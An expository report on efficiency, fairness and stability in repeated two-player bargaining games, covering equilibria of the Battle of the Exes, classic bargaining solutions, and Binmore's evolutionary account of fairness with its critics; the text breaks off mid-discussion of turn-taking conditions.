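# Efficiency, fairness and stability as measures of play in repeated two-player bargaining and conflict games

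## The games and the three questions asked of them

A repeated bargaining or conflict game models two parties who meet many times, who both lose if they fail to agree, and who each prefer a different agreement. Examples are two firms that need a common technical standard but each promote their own design, and two neighbours who share one parking space. Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. It describes such a situation as a game, which consists of the players, the choices open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. The game played once in each round is called the stage game, and a fixed pair of players is called a dyad.

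The games in this report all fit a description in Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), which concerns two people whose interests are neither completely opposed nor completely coincident. Unlike opponents in chess or poker, where whatever one player wins the other loses, they both want to reach some agreement, but they disagree about which one. If they didn't disagree, an observer could judge a pair by counting how often the two succeed. Because they do, the observer also has to ask who gains and, since the same two people keep playing, whether the arrangement they reach holds up.

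### Four games of mixed interest

The textbook example is the battle of the sexes. Luzzati, Guarnieri and Rosa (2025), in *Expanding the educational message conveyed by the “Battle of the Sexes” game*, trace it to a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. A man and a woman must each choose, without talking, between a prize fight and a ballet. He prefers the fight and she prefers the ballet, but both care more about going out together than about what they see. In Luce and Raiffa's numbers, a joint evening at the fight is worth 2 to him and 1 to her, a joint evening at the ballet is worth 1 to him and 2 to her, and an evening apart is worth −1 to each.

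Luzzati and colleagues split each person's payoff into the value of company and the value of the event. If company is worth more than the favourite event, both want to go together and disagree only about which event to attend. If the favourite event is worth more, each does best to go there whatever the other does, and the two have nothing to bargain over.

In chicken, two drivers head straight at each other. If only one swerves, that driver loses face and the other wins, and if neither swerves, they crash. Biologists study the same game as hawk-dove. It goes back to Maynard Smith and Price's *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973), an attempt to explain why animals of one species seldom fight to the death. Their computer simulation matched several fighting styles, among them "Hawk", which always attacks dangerously, and "Mouse", which retreats at once from a dangerous attack. When a Hawk met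 a Mouse, the Hawk averaged 80 points and the Mouse 19.5. Two Mice averaged 29 each, and two Hawks averaged −19.5 each. An animal therefore scores more by playing Hawk against a Mouse and Mouse against a Hawk.

Later versions replace the Mouse with a "Dove". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) describes animals competing for a resource of value V. A Hawk takes all of it from a Dove, two Doves share it equally, and two Hawks fight until one suffers an injury that lowers its payoff by C, which is more than V.

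Bargaining in the narrow sense is dividing a sum under the threat of no deal. For example, two people can share ten dollars if they agree on the shares, and otherwise they get nothing. Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* treats bargaining as a two-person game and assumes that both people are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's tastes. In one simple form of the game, each person writes down a demand. If the demands total ten dollars or less, both people get what they asked for; otherwise neither gets anything.

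Hawkins and Goldstone (2016) introduced the much newer Battle of the Exes, a variation on the battle of the sexes, in *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments*. Two former partners take their coffee break at the same hour in a town with two coffee shops, one better than the other. If they pick the same shop, they run into each other and neither enjoys the break. If they pick different shops, the one at the better shop gets a payoff of *a* and the other gets *b*, where *a* > *b* > 0. With *a* = 4 cents and *b* = 1 cent, the payoffs are as follows, with player 1's listed first.

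| | Player 2 goes to the better shop | Player 2 goes to the worse shop |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 goes to the better shop | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Player 1 goes to the worse shop | 1, 4 | 0, 0 |

A round is a tie if the players collide and lose the reward, and a win for the player who gets the 4 cents.

The Battle of the Exes has nearly the same structure as the battle of the sexes. A player insists by going for the better shop, or for their own favourite event, and yields by doing the opposite. In both games the pair succeeds only if one player insists and the other yields, and the one who insists gets more. In chicken, however, two players who both yield still get something. Two Doves share the resource without a fight, so a single round of hawk-dove can end with equal payoffs and no loss, as can a single division of ten dollars. A single round of the Battle of the Exes gives one player 4 and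 the other 1, or gives both nothing, so players who want equal shares can only get them over several rounds.

### What a single round leads to

The standard tool for predicting play is the Nash equilibrium. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, defined it as a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by being the only one to change. A strategy may be pure, meaning a definite choice, or mixed, meaning that the player chooses at random with set probabilities. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and choices has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed.

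The Battle of the Exes has three equilibria. If player 1 goes to the better shop and player 2 to the worse, player 1 earns 4 cents and player 2 earns 1. Either would earn nothing by switching, since the two would then collide, so this is an equilibrium, as is its mirror image with the players swapped. The two outcomes in which both players choose the same shop and earn nothing are not equilibria. If both are at the better shop, either can gain 1 cent by leaving, and if both are at the worse shop, either can gain 4.

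The remaining equilibrium is mixed. Nash showed that a player in equilibrium uses a choice only if no other choice would pay more, so a player who mixes between two shops must expect the same from both. Let *p* be the probability that the other player goes to the better shop. Going there yourself pays *a* if the other player stays away, which is worth *a*(1 − *p*) on average. Going to the worse shop pays *b* if the other player is at the better one, which is worth *bp*. The two are equal when

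*a*(1 − *p*) = *bp*, and therefore *p* = *a*/(*a* + *b*).

The same calculation for the other player gives the same probability. With payoffs of 4 and 1, each player goes to the better shop with probability 4/5. This is the only equilibrium in which either player mixes, because a player who mixes must be indifferent between the shops, which requires the other player to go to the better shop with probability 4/5 and so to mix too.

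In this equilibrium, the players collide at the better shop with probability 16/25 and at the worse shop with probability 1/25, so they tie in 17 rounds out of 25. Each earns 0.8 cents a round on average, less than the 1 cent that a player gets for always giving way. The average is *ab*/(*a* + *b*), which is smaller than *b* for any payoffs. The players also waste more rounds on ties when the prize is bigger. With payoffs of 2 and 1, each player goes to the better shop only two times in three, and they tie in 5 rounds out of 9.

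Nash also proved that every finite game has an equilibrium that treats players in identical positions identically. In the Battle of the Exes, this is the mixed equilibrium. Two strangers who play once and have nothing to tell them apart therefore face a choice between equilibria that pay them unequally and one that gives them equal expected payoffs but wastes most of the money.

The other games have the same difficulty in varying degrees. In Luce and Raiffa's battle of the sexes, the mixed equilibrium is worth 1/5 to each person, while a partner who gives in gets 1. In hawk-dove, each animal plays Hawk with probability V/C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this as the game's only equilibrium, which is right for animals that must all follow one rule, but two players who can tell their roles apart have two more, with one as Hawk and the other as Dove. When two people write down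 demands for shares of ten dollars, every split that uses up the whole sum is an equilibrium, from five each to nine and one, because asking for more leaves both with nothing and asking for less loses money. Both demanding all ten is also an equilibrium, because they get nothing and neither can gain by lowering the demand alone.

### What repetition makes possible

Over many rounds, players can respond to earlier play, and patterns appear that cannot occur in a single round. The Battle of the Exes has four named patterns of this kind.

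Dominance is the unequal equilibrium played over and over: one player takes the better shop every day and the other puts up with it.

In alternation, the players take turns getting the better outcome. Each round is one of the two unequal equilibria, and the inequality cancels out across rounds if the turns are equal. No payoff is wasted when the turns are unequal either. If player 1 takes the better shop two days out of three, player 1 averages 3 cents a day and player 2 averages 2.

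Signal-following requires a random event that both players can see. Hawkins and Goldstone suggest imagining the two shops as mobile carts, placed at random in two spots in town each morning. If one player always goes to the north spot and the other to the south, they never meet, and each gets the good coffee about half the time. This is an example of a correlated equilibrium, in which each player acts on a signal and neither gains by ignoring it while the other follows it. A player assigned the bad coffee who goes to the good one instead runs into the other player and gets nothing.

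Robert Aumann formalised correlated equilibrium in 1974. Luzzati and colleagues point out that he explained it with a game that has the structure of the battle of the sexes, with payoffs of 2 and 1 for agreement and 0 otherwise. Each player expects 2/3 from mixing independently and 3/2 from following a shared coin toss. Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin, whom Luzzati and colleagues cite, noted that the players can replace the coin by each naming "odd" or "even" at the same moment, with a match meaning one event and a mismatch the other. A weighted coin also works, though it favours one side. In chicken and hawk-dove, the signal can be as simple as who arrived first. *Conflict and convention in dynamic networks* (Foley, Forber and colleagues, 2018) describes a convention in these games as a correlated equilibrium that avoids any clash between aggressive strategies.

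Players who find no pattern play randomly. They may use the 4/5 equilibrium mixture, or each may toss a private coin. They do better with private coins because they then tie only half the time. But against a coin-tosser the better shop is worth 2 cents on average and the worse shop half a cent, so anybody who notices will start going to the better shop more often.

| Pattern, with payoffs of 4 and 1 | Player 1's average per round | Player 2's average per round | Share of rounds tied |
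|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance by player 1 | 4 | 1 | none |
| Alternation in equal turns | 2.5 | 2.5 | none |
| Signal-following with a fair signal | 2.5 | 2.5 | none |
| Private coin tosses | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1 in 2 |
| Equilibrium mixture | 0.8 | 0.8 | 17 in 25 |

### Waste, shares and persistence

For any of these patterns, we can ask how much of the available reward the players collect, how evenly they share it, and whether the pattern lasts. These properties are usually called efficiency, fairness and stability. Hawkins and Goldstone took them from the game theorist Ken Binmore, citing his book *Natural Justice*. Binmore (2007) explains in *The Origins of Fair Play* that *Natural Justice* condenses a longer work on how fairness norms evolved.

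A pattern of play is stable in theory if no player gains by departing from it, and stable in data if the record of play is persistent and predictable. A pattern can be stable in one sense but not the other. The 4/5 mixture, for example, is an equilibrium and so stable in theory, but a record of it looks like noise.

Dominance is stable in the theoretical sense if the winning player will never back down, because the losing player, who always gets 1 cent, then cannot gain by contesting the better shop. But a contested round costs the losing player only a cent, and if the winner does back down, every later round brings 3 cents more. Whether dominance lasts therefore depends on whether the losing player believes the winner will back down.

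Efficiency alone does not distinguish dominance from alternation or signal-following. Pairs that follow any of these patterns collect 5 cents in every round, so a pair in which one person always loses out scores as high as a pair that takes turns. Fairness alone does not measure how much money a pair collects. Two people who toss private coins earn equal amounts in the long run but lose half the money, and two people who both insist on the better shop every day are equal because both earn nothing.

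That stubborn pair is predictable and treats both players equally, so it would pass the tests of stability and fairness while earning nothing. Dominance is stable and efficient but unfair. A pair can also be efficient and fair without settling into a pattern. Hawkins and Goldstone give the example of people walking through a busy marketplace, who avoid one another afresh each time and have no rule about who steps aside. Two players who could see each other moving might do the same, with one or the other unpredictably giving way at the last moment. In *Disagreeing to Agree*, Indiana University's account for general readers, the researchers apply all three tests. Always leaving the better shop to one person is unfair, and choosing at random means meeting often and never reaching a stable solution.

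Alternation and signal-following are both efficient, fair and stable, and an observer has to look at the players' choices to tell them apart. A record of who won each round shows alternation as a strict back and forth, but it makes signal-following look like chance, because chance decides who wins. The regularity in signal-following is in where each player goes. Signal-following is fair only on average. Over ten rounds, alternation always gives each player five wins, while a fair signal does so only about a quarter of the time.

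## Efficient and fair agreements in bargaining theory

An agreement is Pareto efficient (named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto) if no other agreement the same people could have reached would make one of them better off without making another worse off. This criterion rules out only waste. In the Battle of the Exes, dominance, alternation and every lopsided way of taking turns are all Pareto efficient, because under each of them one player can gain only at the other's expense.

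Having the largest total payoff is a stricter test than Pareto efficiency. An agreement with the largest total is always Pareto efficient, since a change that helped one person and hurt nobody would raise the total, but a Pareto efficient agreement can have a smaller total. Ślepowroński, in *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy. The Case of Ken Binmore*, repeats an example from Binmore's book *Natural Justice* in which Adam and Eve must agree on one of ten places to meet. Place 6 is worth 28 to Adam and 26 to Eve, place 7 is worth 34 and 22, and place 8 is worth 40 and 18. Nine of the ten places are Pareto efficient, but only place 8 has the largest total, 58.

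We can add amounts in cents directly, but the payoffs in bargaining theory are utilities, which are numbers that represent a person's preferences. A utility scale has an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit, like a temperature scale. If we double all of Eve's numbers, they still represent the same preferences and the same nine places are still efficient, but the largest total moves from place 8 to place 3. Place 3 is worth 16 to Adam and, before the doubling, 34 to Eve. Before adding their utilities, we have to decide how many of Adam's units equal one of Eve's. Economists call this an interpersonal comparison of utility.

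### Four ways to pick one agreement

Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) reduced a bargain to the payoff pairs two people could reach by agreeing and the pair they get if they don't, called the disagreement point. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one reachable pair for each such problem.

Suppose A and B have a hundred tickets to divide. Each ticket is worth 1 to A and 2 to B, and B can use at most 60. If they make no deal, both get zero. Let *u* be A's payoff and *v* be B's. If they waste no tickets, *v* = 200 − 2*u*, with *u* anywhere from 40 to 100. A can therefore get at most 100 and B at most 120.

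Nash's solution is the deal with the largest product of gains,

(*u* − *u*₀)(*v* − *v*₀),

where *u*₀ and *v*₀ are the disagreement payoffs. Here the product is *u*(200 − 2*u*), which peaks at *u* = 50, so A gets 50 and B gets 100. At that point, moving a ticket from A to B costs A 2 per cent of A's payoff and adds 2 per cent to B's. At any other division that wastes no tickets and leaves B below the limit of 60, some transfer would bring one of them a larger percentage gain than the other's percentage loss.

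Nash derived his product rule from four axioms. The deal must be Pareto efficient. If the problem looks the same from both sides, both people must get the same. Changing the zero or the unit of either person's scale must not change which deal they reach. If some deals become impossible but the chosen one remains available, it must still be chosen. Economists call this last axiom independence of irrelevant alternatives. Nash proved that only his rule satisfies all four.

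The ticket problem shows how the proof works. If we measure B's payoff in units twice as large, so that a ticket is worth 1 to each person, and ignore the limit on how many B can use, the problem is symmetric and the solution must give each person 50 tickets. Returning to B's old units changes B's payoff from 50 to 100 but doesn't change the division of tickets. Restoring the limit rules out only deals in which B uses more than 60 tickets, so the even split remains the solution.

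It is the last axiom that Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky rejected, 25 years after Nash. Suppose the best deals lie on straight lines from (0, 100) through (75, 75) to (100, 0), with A's payoff first. Nash's solution is (75, 75). Now let the possibilities improve, so that the best deals lie on a single line from (0, 100) to (100, 70). Whatever A gets, B can now have at least as much as before, and usually more. Nash's solution nevertheless moves to (100, 70), and B loses 5. Kalai and Smorodinsky put a monotonicity axiom in place of independence: if A's best possible payoff is unchanged and B's prospects improve in this way, B must not end up with less. Together with Nash's other three axioms, it leads to the efficient deal at which

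(*u* − *u*₀)/(*u*max − *u*₀) = (*v* − *v*₀)/(*v*max − *v*₀),

where *u*max and *v*max are the most that each could get from a deal that leaves the other no worse off than having none. With the tickets, both receive 62.5 per cent of their best, which is 62.5 for A and 75 for B. Without the limit of 60, this solution would also be (50, 100). The limit therefore costs B 25, even though B would never have reached it at an equal split.

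The egalitarian solution is the best deal at which the gains are equal, *u* − *u*₀ = *v* − *v*₀. Kalai later derived it and its weighted versions from a stronger monotonicity axiom, under which nobody loses when new deals become possible and no old ones disappear. However, the solution depends on the units and can conflict with Pareto efficiency. If B could use only 20 tickets, B could get no more than 40, and equal gains would require giving A 40 tickets and throwing away another 40. The usual fix is to give the worse-off person as much as possible and then give the other whatever is left, which leads to (80, 40).

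The utilitarian solution maximises *u* + *v*. It also depends on the units in which each player's utility is measured, and it ignores the disagreement point. Its advantage is that the timing of the agreement doesn't matter. If a coin toss will decide which of two problems the pair faces, the deals that maximise the expected total before the toss also maximise the total after it. In the ticket problem, the utilitarian solution gives B every ticket that B can use.

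| Solution | What it equalises or maximises | A's payoff | B's payoff | Tickets to A and B | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | product of gains | 50 | 100 | 50 and 50 | 150 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | share of each person's best | 62.5 | 75 | 62.5 and 37.5 | 137.5 |
| Egalitarian | gains | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 and 33.3 | 133.3 |
| Utilitarian | total | 40 | 120 | 40 and 60 | 160 |

All four divisions are Pareto efficient. (A lottery can settle the fractions of a ticket.)

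### What to count as equal

Three of the four divisions in the table are equal in some sense. The Nash point splits the tickets equally, the egalitarian point splits the payoff equally, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky point gives each person equal progress towards their best payoff. A split of 50 tickets each is perfectly fair when measured by tickets alone, but scores a half when the smaller payoff is divided by the larger.

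The egalitarian and utilitarian divisions also depend on the scale used for each player's payoff. If B's payoff is rescaled so that a ticket is worth 1 to B, the egalitarian division becomes 50 tickets each, and the utilitarian rule no longer selects a single deal, because every division that wastes no tickets has a total payoff of 100. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky divisions of the tickets do not change. Anyone using the egalitarian or utilitarian rule therefore needs a prior view of how much a ticket is worth to B compared with A.

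Such a view rests on what Binmore calls empathetic preferences, which are preferences between being one person in one situation and another person in another. In an example of Binmore's that Ślepowroński cites, someone who knows that Eve is modest, and that Adam likes apples but doesn't mind being naked, might rather be Eve wearing a fig leaf than Adam eating an apple. The economist John Harsanyi showed that, under mild conditions, a consistent set of these preferences amounts to a rate of exchange between Adam's units of utility and Eve's. Two observers may have different rates.

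The Battle of the Exes avoids most of these difficulties if we treat the cents as the payoffs. By taking turns in different proportions, the players can reach any pair of average payoffs between (4, 1) and (1, 4). Nash's rule, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and the egalitarian rule all give each player 2.5 cents. The utilitarian rule ranks alternation and dominance equally, as both yield a total of 5 cents a round. Disagreement about what to equalise matters in practice once the players' stakes differ.

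### Binmore's three requirements

In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon* (Binmore, 2006), Binmore uses Nash's solution to predict what two rational people would agree on if they bargained face to face with whatever power they had. His two candidates for a fairness norm are instead the utilitarian and egalitarian solutions, and he sets out to explain which of them people acquired and why they needed such a norm at all.

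Binmore begins with the social contract, by which he means the common understandings that let the members of a society coordinate. Such a contract has to be an equilibrium because nobody stands outside society to enforce it and, as he put it in *The Origins of Fair Play*, "only equilibria are self-policing". Police officers and judges are players too, and laws stop working in the long run if enforcing them runs against the interests of the people whose duty it is. Among hunter-gatherers, the group itself punishes an offender, first by laughing at them, then by refusing to speak to them, and only in the end by expelling them.

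When people interact repeatedly, however, many arrangements are equilibria, a result game theorists call the folk theorem, and some of these arrangements are wasteful. Seabright (2006), in *The evolution of fairness norms*, reads Binmore as relying on competition between societies to spread the norms of the successful ones. Binmore adds that people copy neighbours who do well. Efficient contracts should therefore displace wasteful ones over time.

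Many efficient equilibria remain, and they favour different people. A leader could choose among them, but foraging bands had no leaders. According to Binmore, fairness evolved as a way to choose without one. Like the rule about which side of the road to drive on, it coordinates people on one equilibrium, but here people care which equilibrium they end up with.

The order is therefore stability, then efficiency, then fairness, with each condition narrowing the set of available contracts. In his lecture, Binmore treats fairness as a way of choosing among equilibria, and he tells reformers to work out which contracts are feasible before asking which is best. Widerquist (2009), in *Review of Ken Binmore, Natural Justice*, finds the same order in the book, where a contract succeeds only if it is stable and efficient, and people can pick a fair one from those that are. Miller and Zissimos (2021),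 in *Without liberty and justice, what extremes to expect?*, also list the three conditions in this sequence. Binmore puts fairness last because people cannot choose a fair arrangement that nobody has a reason to keep. He does not argue that fairness matters least to them.

### Why the egalitarian rule, and with what weights

Binmore bases the content of the fairness norm on the philosopher John Rawls's original position, in which people choose a social contract without knowing which member of society they will be. He thinks people came to reason this way through sharing food. Two foragers who agree in the morning to share the day's catch don't know which of them will come home empty-handed, so each considers the deal from both sides. They need to imagine only a little more to bargain as though each might turn out to be the other person.

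Harsanyi and Rawls started from the same position, but Harsanyi arrived at the utilitarian rule and Rawls at one that puts the worst-off first. Binmore's choice between them depends on whether an outside power can enforce the agreement. Suppose two people agree on how to divide the tickets between roles A and B before a fair coin assigns the roles, and suppose that their units are comparable. If an outside power will hold them to the deal, both prefer the utilitarian division, which is worth 80 on average, to the egalitarian one, which is worth 66.7. Without an outside power, the person who turns out to be A has 40 under the utilitarian division and can demand a new toss, which is worth 80 on average. Under the egalitarian division, neither would gain from a new toss, so the deal needs no outside enforcement. Early humans had no courts, and Binmore concludes that their norm was egalitarian.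 The economist Robert Sugden, commenting on the lecture, describes the right to a new toss as one of Binmore's departures from his predecessors.

His version of the rule has weights, which he calls social indices:

(*u* − *u*₀)/*w*A = (*v* − *v*₀)/*w*B.

This matches a finding from psychology experiments, in which people call a division fair if each person's gain is in proportion to that person's worth. A higher index brings a larger gain. Under the weighted utilitarian rule, which maximises *u*/*w*A + *v*/*w*B, a higher index brings a smaller one. (Ślepowroński has the two effects the other way round.)

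Binmore suggests that the indices began as degrees of kinship. A full cousin shares a rare gene with probability one eighth, so evolution should lead people to count a cousin's welfare at an eighth of their own. People treated strangers as honorary relatives, with a degree of kinship set by custom. Binmore argues that in a fixed setting custom will change until the egalitarian point coincides with the Nash point. The ratio *w*B/*w*A is then the slope of the line from the disagreement point to the Nash point. For the tickets that slope is 2, so B's index is twice A's and the "egalitarian" division is 50 tickets each, with payoffs of 50 and 100. In the meeting example, where missing each other is worth 4 to Adam and 2 to Eve, Nash's solution is place 7. Adam gains 30 there and Eve gains 20, so Adam's index must settle at one and a half times Eve's.

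The effect of the weights shows when circumstances change faster than custom. Miller and Zissimos describe a case where new technology greatly improves one side's prospects. The old indices protect the other side's share until cultural change lowers that side's index. The same happens in the ticket problem if each ticket becomes worth 4 to B, measured in B's old units. With the old indices of 1 and 2, A now gets 66.7 tickets, and the payoffs rise by a third, from (50, 100) to (66.7, 133.3). As the indices adjust to the new Nash point, the division drifts back to 50 tickets each and the payoffs become (50, 200), which returns A to its original payoff.

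Binmore's theory is hard to use as a test of fairness, because an observer who chooses the indices after the fact can make any efficient division in which both people gain count as egalitarian. Binmore avoids this by tying the indices to the Nash solution, but then what people in a settled society call fair is what their bargaining power would have got them anyway. He accepts that fairness, in his account, is a way of balancing power and not a substitute for it. Measuring fairness in a record of play with equal weights is a different and more demanding judgement, and it cannot rely on Binmore's theory for support.

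### Objections and Binmore's replies

The step from stability to efficiency is less secure than the step before it, as one of Binmore's own examples shows. In the stag hunt, two hunters get 4 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both go their own way. Someone who cooperates alone gets nothing, while the partner gets 3. Mutual cooperation and going separate ways are both equilibria. If the pair is stuck at 2 each, Adam cannot persuade Eve to switch by promising to cooperate. He benefits from her cooperation whatever he plans to do, so she learns nothing from his promise. Evolution may also be slow to move them. Ślepowroński reports that Binmore accepts that social evolution can end at an inefficient equilibrium, and that Binmore regards fairness partly as a faster way out. Competition between societies can therefore make efficient contracts more likely but cannot guarantee them, and a pair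 of players in a laboratory has no rival society to compete with.

Seabright objects to treating how people keep an agreement and how they choose one as separate problems. If hunter-gatherers watched one another closely enough for selfish people to keep to the rules, he argues, they could have settled the division by bargaining alone, and a gene for moral scruples would have put its owner at a disadvantage. If they did not watch so closely, a sense of justice might have helped them coordinate, but the arrangements it selected would have collapsed, because a selfish person foraging alone who found honey could eat some and hide the rest. Seabright therefore supposes that people are not wholly selfish. Some return kindness and punish cheating even when doing so leaves them worse off, and a few such people are enough to make a reputation for trustworthiness valuable to everyone else. On this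 view a sense of fairness also helps people keep an agreement.

In his writings, Binmore answers both halves of the dilemma. He argues that plain bargaining would not be enough, because fairness solves everyday problems that nobody has time to bargain over, such as who goes through a door first or how far two people move aside in a corridor. Seabright counters that a band could meet now and then to agree on general rules, which would cover familiar cases but hardly every new one. Binmore also questions unselfish motives, asking why evolution would have kept them and noting that nearly all laboratory subjects stop cooperating after about ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does. Seabright replies that this is less true of other games, and that unselfish people may benefit from being recognisable, for example by their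 laughter, which is very hard to fake.

Binmore has the stronger argument about bargaining, but his evidence on motives is too narrow to settle that part of the disagreement. The question of motives affects how to interpret data. If Seabright is right, an unfair pattern of play should be harder to sustain than a fair one with the same incentives, so an observer cannot treat fairness and stability as independent properties of a pair of players.

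Sugden doubts that people use the original position at all. When two drivers meet at a crossroads, whoever arrived first goes first, and when both roads have queues, the drivers end up taking turns. Each driver follows the rule because the others do, and resents people who break it, without having to imagine a bargain behind a veil of ignorance. Sugden suspects that the rule spread because it is easy to learn and apply to new situations. Binmore replied that he too believes norms evolve gradually, and that an equilibrium can be read as either the choice of rational players or the end point of an evolutionary process. This reply defends his use of game theory in general but gives no evidence for the original position, and Sugden's explanation of turn-taking is simpler.

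The other critics address how Binmore wants the theory to be used. Widerquist objects to his relativism, under which justice is whatever the prevailing contract requires, so a slave who tries to escape would be acting immorally. Widerquist also finds the proposed reforms vague, since accepting any stable and efficient contract gives reform no particular direction. For the sake of argument, Ślepowroński accepts the account of how fairness evolved and asks whether it supports wider use of fairness in public policy. Binmore repeatedly warns against extending the arrangements of small groups to whole societies, yet he wants the original position used on large questions. He also never compares fairness with other ways of coordinating, such as markets, hierarchies and law. Ślepowroński proposes that fairness govern local matters and other institutions handle the rest.

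In the lecture, Binmore calls his theory descriptive and says that neither he nor anyone else has moral authority for their hopes of reform. This answers the charge that he derives values from facts, but it doesn't resolve Widerquist's example of the escaping slave. Binmore acknowledges that the sense of fairness did not evolve for problems as large as a nation's. He proposes using it more widely on practical grounds, since people already have it and may as well try it. He mentions leaders as another way to choose an equilibrium, but the lecture lacks the comparison that Ślepowroński asks for, which a practical proposal needs. The dispute doesn't affect small cases, such as who gets a parking space or whose turn it is to wash the dishes. Binmore lists both among the problems that fairness solves, and both fall within the local range that Ślepowroński would leave to it.

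## Stability in repeated-game theory, and whether all three can hold at once

Binmore's first condition for a social contract is that it must be an equilibrium, because nobody outside society can enforce it. Two players who meet every day also have no outside enforcer. But game theorists define a lasting equilibrium in several ways, and a pattern of play can meet one definition and fail another.

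### Senses of stability

In a repeated game, a strategy is a plan for what to do in the first round and after every possible sequence of earlier moves. Nash's definition of equilibrium applies to these plans as well as to single choices, but it doesn't restrict threats that the players never have to carry out. Suppose two players of the Battle of the Exes take turns at the better shop, and each plans to go there every day from then on if either misses a turn. These plans are a Nash equilibrium, since neither player wants to trigger the threat. But if one did miss a turn, either player could earn a cent a day by abandoning the threat and going to the worse shop.

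A subgame-perfect equilibrium must remain an equilibrium after every possible history, including those that never occur if everyone keeps to the plan. The threat to collide forever fails this test. A threat to return to the 4/5 mixture passes because the mixture is already an equilibrium of each round. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* gives an example from the prisoner's dilemma in which one player always blames the other. The second player plans to do the same, but to stay silent for good once the first has been silent ten times. These plans form a Nash equilibrium because the exception never comes into play.

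A strategy is evolutionarily stable, in Maynard Smith and Price's sense, if a few newcomers to a population who play anything else earn less than the established players. The wasteful 4/5 mixture is evolutionarily stable when strangers play the Battle of the Exes once. A newcomer who goes to the better shop with some other probability *q* earns as much as an established player would when facing established players, but 5(0.8 − *q*)² less than an established player would when facing another newcomer. A population can therefore be stable in this sense while it loses 17 rounds out of 25 to ties.

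Repetition may help stability and efficiency hold together. Demichelis (2012), in *Evolution towards efficient coordination in repeated games*, shows that evolutionarily stable sets of strategies have nearly efficient payoffs when the game is long, because players can use their early moves as messages. His opening example is a game in which both players prefer the same outcome. Binmore, Piccione and Samuelson, in *Evolutionary Stability in Alternating-Offers Bargaining Games*, find a similar result for bargainers who take turns making offers until one of them accepts. They modify the definition of evolutionary stability so that a simple strategy beats a more complex one that earns the same, and find that bargainers with a stable strategy agree at once. Neither result guarantees that the players get equal shares.

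Stochastic stability allows for people who keep making mistakes. In a 1993 model by the economist H. Peyton Young, people from two groups, say landlords and tenants, meet in pairs and write down demands for shares of a sum. Each person looks at a sample of the other group's past demands and makes the best reply to it, but sometimes makes a different demand by mistake. The groups settle on a convention, and a run of mistakes can move them to a different one. If mistakes become very rare, the groups spend almost all their time at the convention that is hardest to displace, which is called stochastically stable.

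Suppose the convention for dividing the hundred tickets is 50 each, and some members of group B ask for 51 by mistake. Someone in group A who keeps asking for 50 sometimes gets nothing, while asking for 49 is safe. Asking for 49 is better once more than 1 in 50 (2 per cent) of the demands in the sample are mistakes. The same holds with the groups reversed. If the convention is 40 for A and 60 for B, group B lowers its demand once more than 1 in 60 (1.7 per cent) of the demands it sees are too high. The even split takes the highest rate of mistakes to upset, and it is also Nash's solution. If one group has larger samples, it takes more mistakes to make that group lower its demand, so the group ends up with a larger share.

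Sáez-Martí and Weibull (1999), in *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model*, let some people respond to the reply they expect from the other side. This gives them an advantage in some cases, but the Nash solution remains the only long-run outcome if everyone is equally well informed about past play. Letting people propose whole contracts matters more, because a process like Young's then selects the Kalai-Smorodinsky division. Binmore, Samuelson and Young (2003), in *Equilibrium selection in bargaining models*, compare two models of how people learn and find different conditions for an outcome to be stochastically stable.

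In the Battle of the Exes, the two conventions that give one group the better shop are mirror images. They are equally easy to overturn, so stochastic stability doesn't favor either one. Stochastic stability also describes groups whose members change partners, so for a fixed pair the useful definition of stability is subgame-perfect equilibrium.

### The folk theorem

Whether a pattern of play lasts depends partly on how much players care about later rounds. Theorists usually represent this by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9, a cent in the next round is worth 0.9 cents now, and a cent in the round after that is worth 0.81 cents. The same number can stand for the probability that there will be another round. A player's discounted average is the constant payoff per round that would be worth as much as the player's actual payoffs.

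The folk theorem uses the minmax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the other player can hold you to if you always make the best reply. *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker, 2025) gives a version in which sufficiently patient players can repeat for ever any combination of choices that gives each of them more than their minmax payoff. More general versions cover the average payoffs from any pattern of play. In the proofs, if you depart from the pattern, the other player punishes you so that you do worse afterwards than if you had kept to it.

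In the Battle of the Exes with payoffs of 4 and 1, the minmax payoff is 0.8 cents, because the worst your opponent can do to you is play the 4/5 mixture. Patient players can therefore sustain any pattern that pays each of them more than 0.8 cents on average. These patterns cover about three quarters of the possible pairs of average payoffs. They include dominance, alternation and every lopsided way of taking turns. They also include deliberately colliding three days out of five and taking turns on the rest, which pays each player 1 cent a day and wastes 60 per cent of the money. Neither player departs from this pattern if doing so leads to the mixture, which pays only 0.8 cents.

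Theoretical stability therefore rules out very little. A theory of how people play has to add something that selects one equilibrium, or at least narrows the set to a few.

### Why turn-taking holds in some games without patience

Alternation in the Battle of the Exes is an equilibrium at any discount factor. Each round is one of the stage game's unequal equilibria, so a player who goes to the better shop out of turn loses a cent in that round and gains nothing later. Alternation therefore doesn't need the threats that the folk theorem uses.

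Lau and Mui (2011), in *Using turn taking to achieve intertemporal cooperation and symmetry*, work out when this holds for a whole family of games in which each player chooses between a tough and a soft action. Write *h* for the payoff to the tough player when the other is soft, *l* for the soft player's payoff, and *t* for what each gets when both are tough. If *t* is below *l*, as in chicken or the battle of the sexes, a player whose turn it is to be soft has no reason to be tough, and turn-taking works for any δ. If *t* is above *l*, that player gains *t* − *l* by being tough now, but gives up *h* − *t* in the next round, when it would have been their turn to do well. Turn-taking then survives only if

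δ > (*t* − *l*)/(*h* − *t*).

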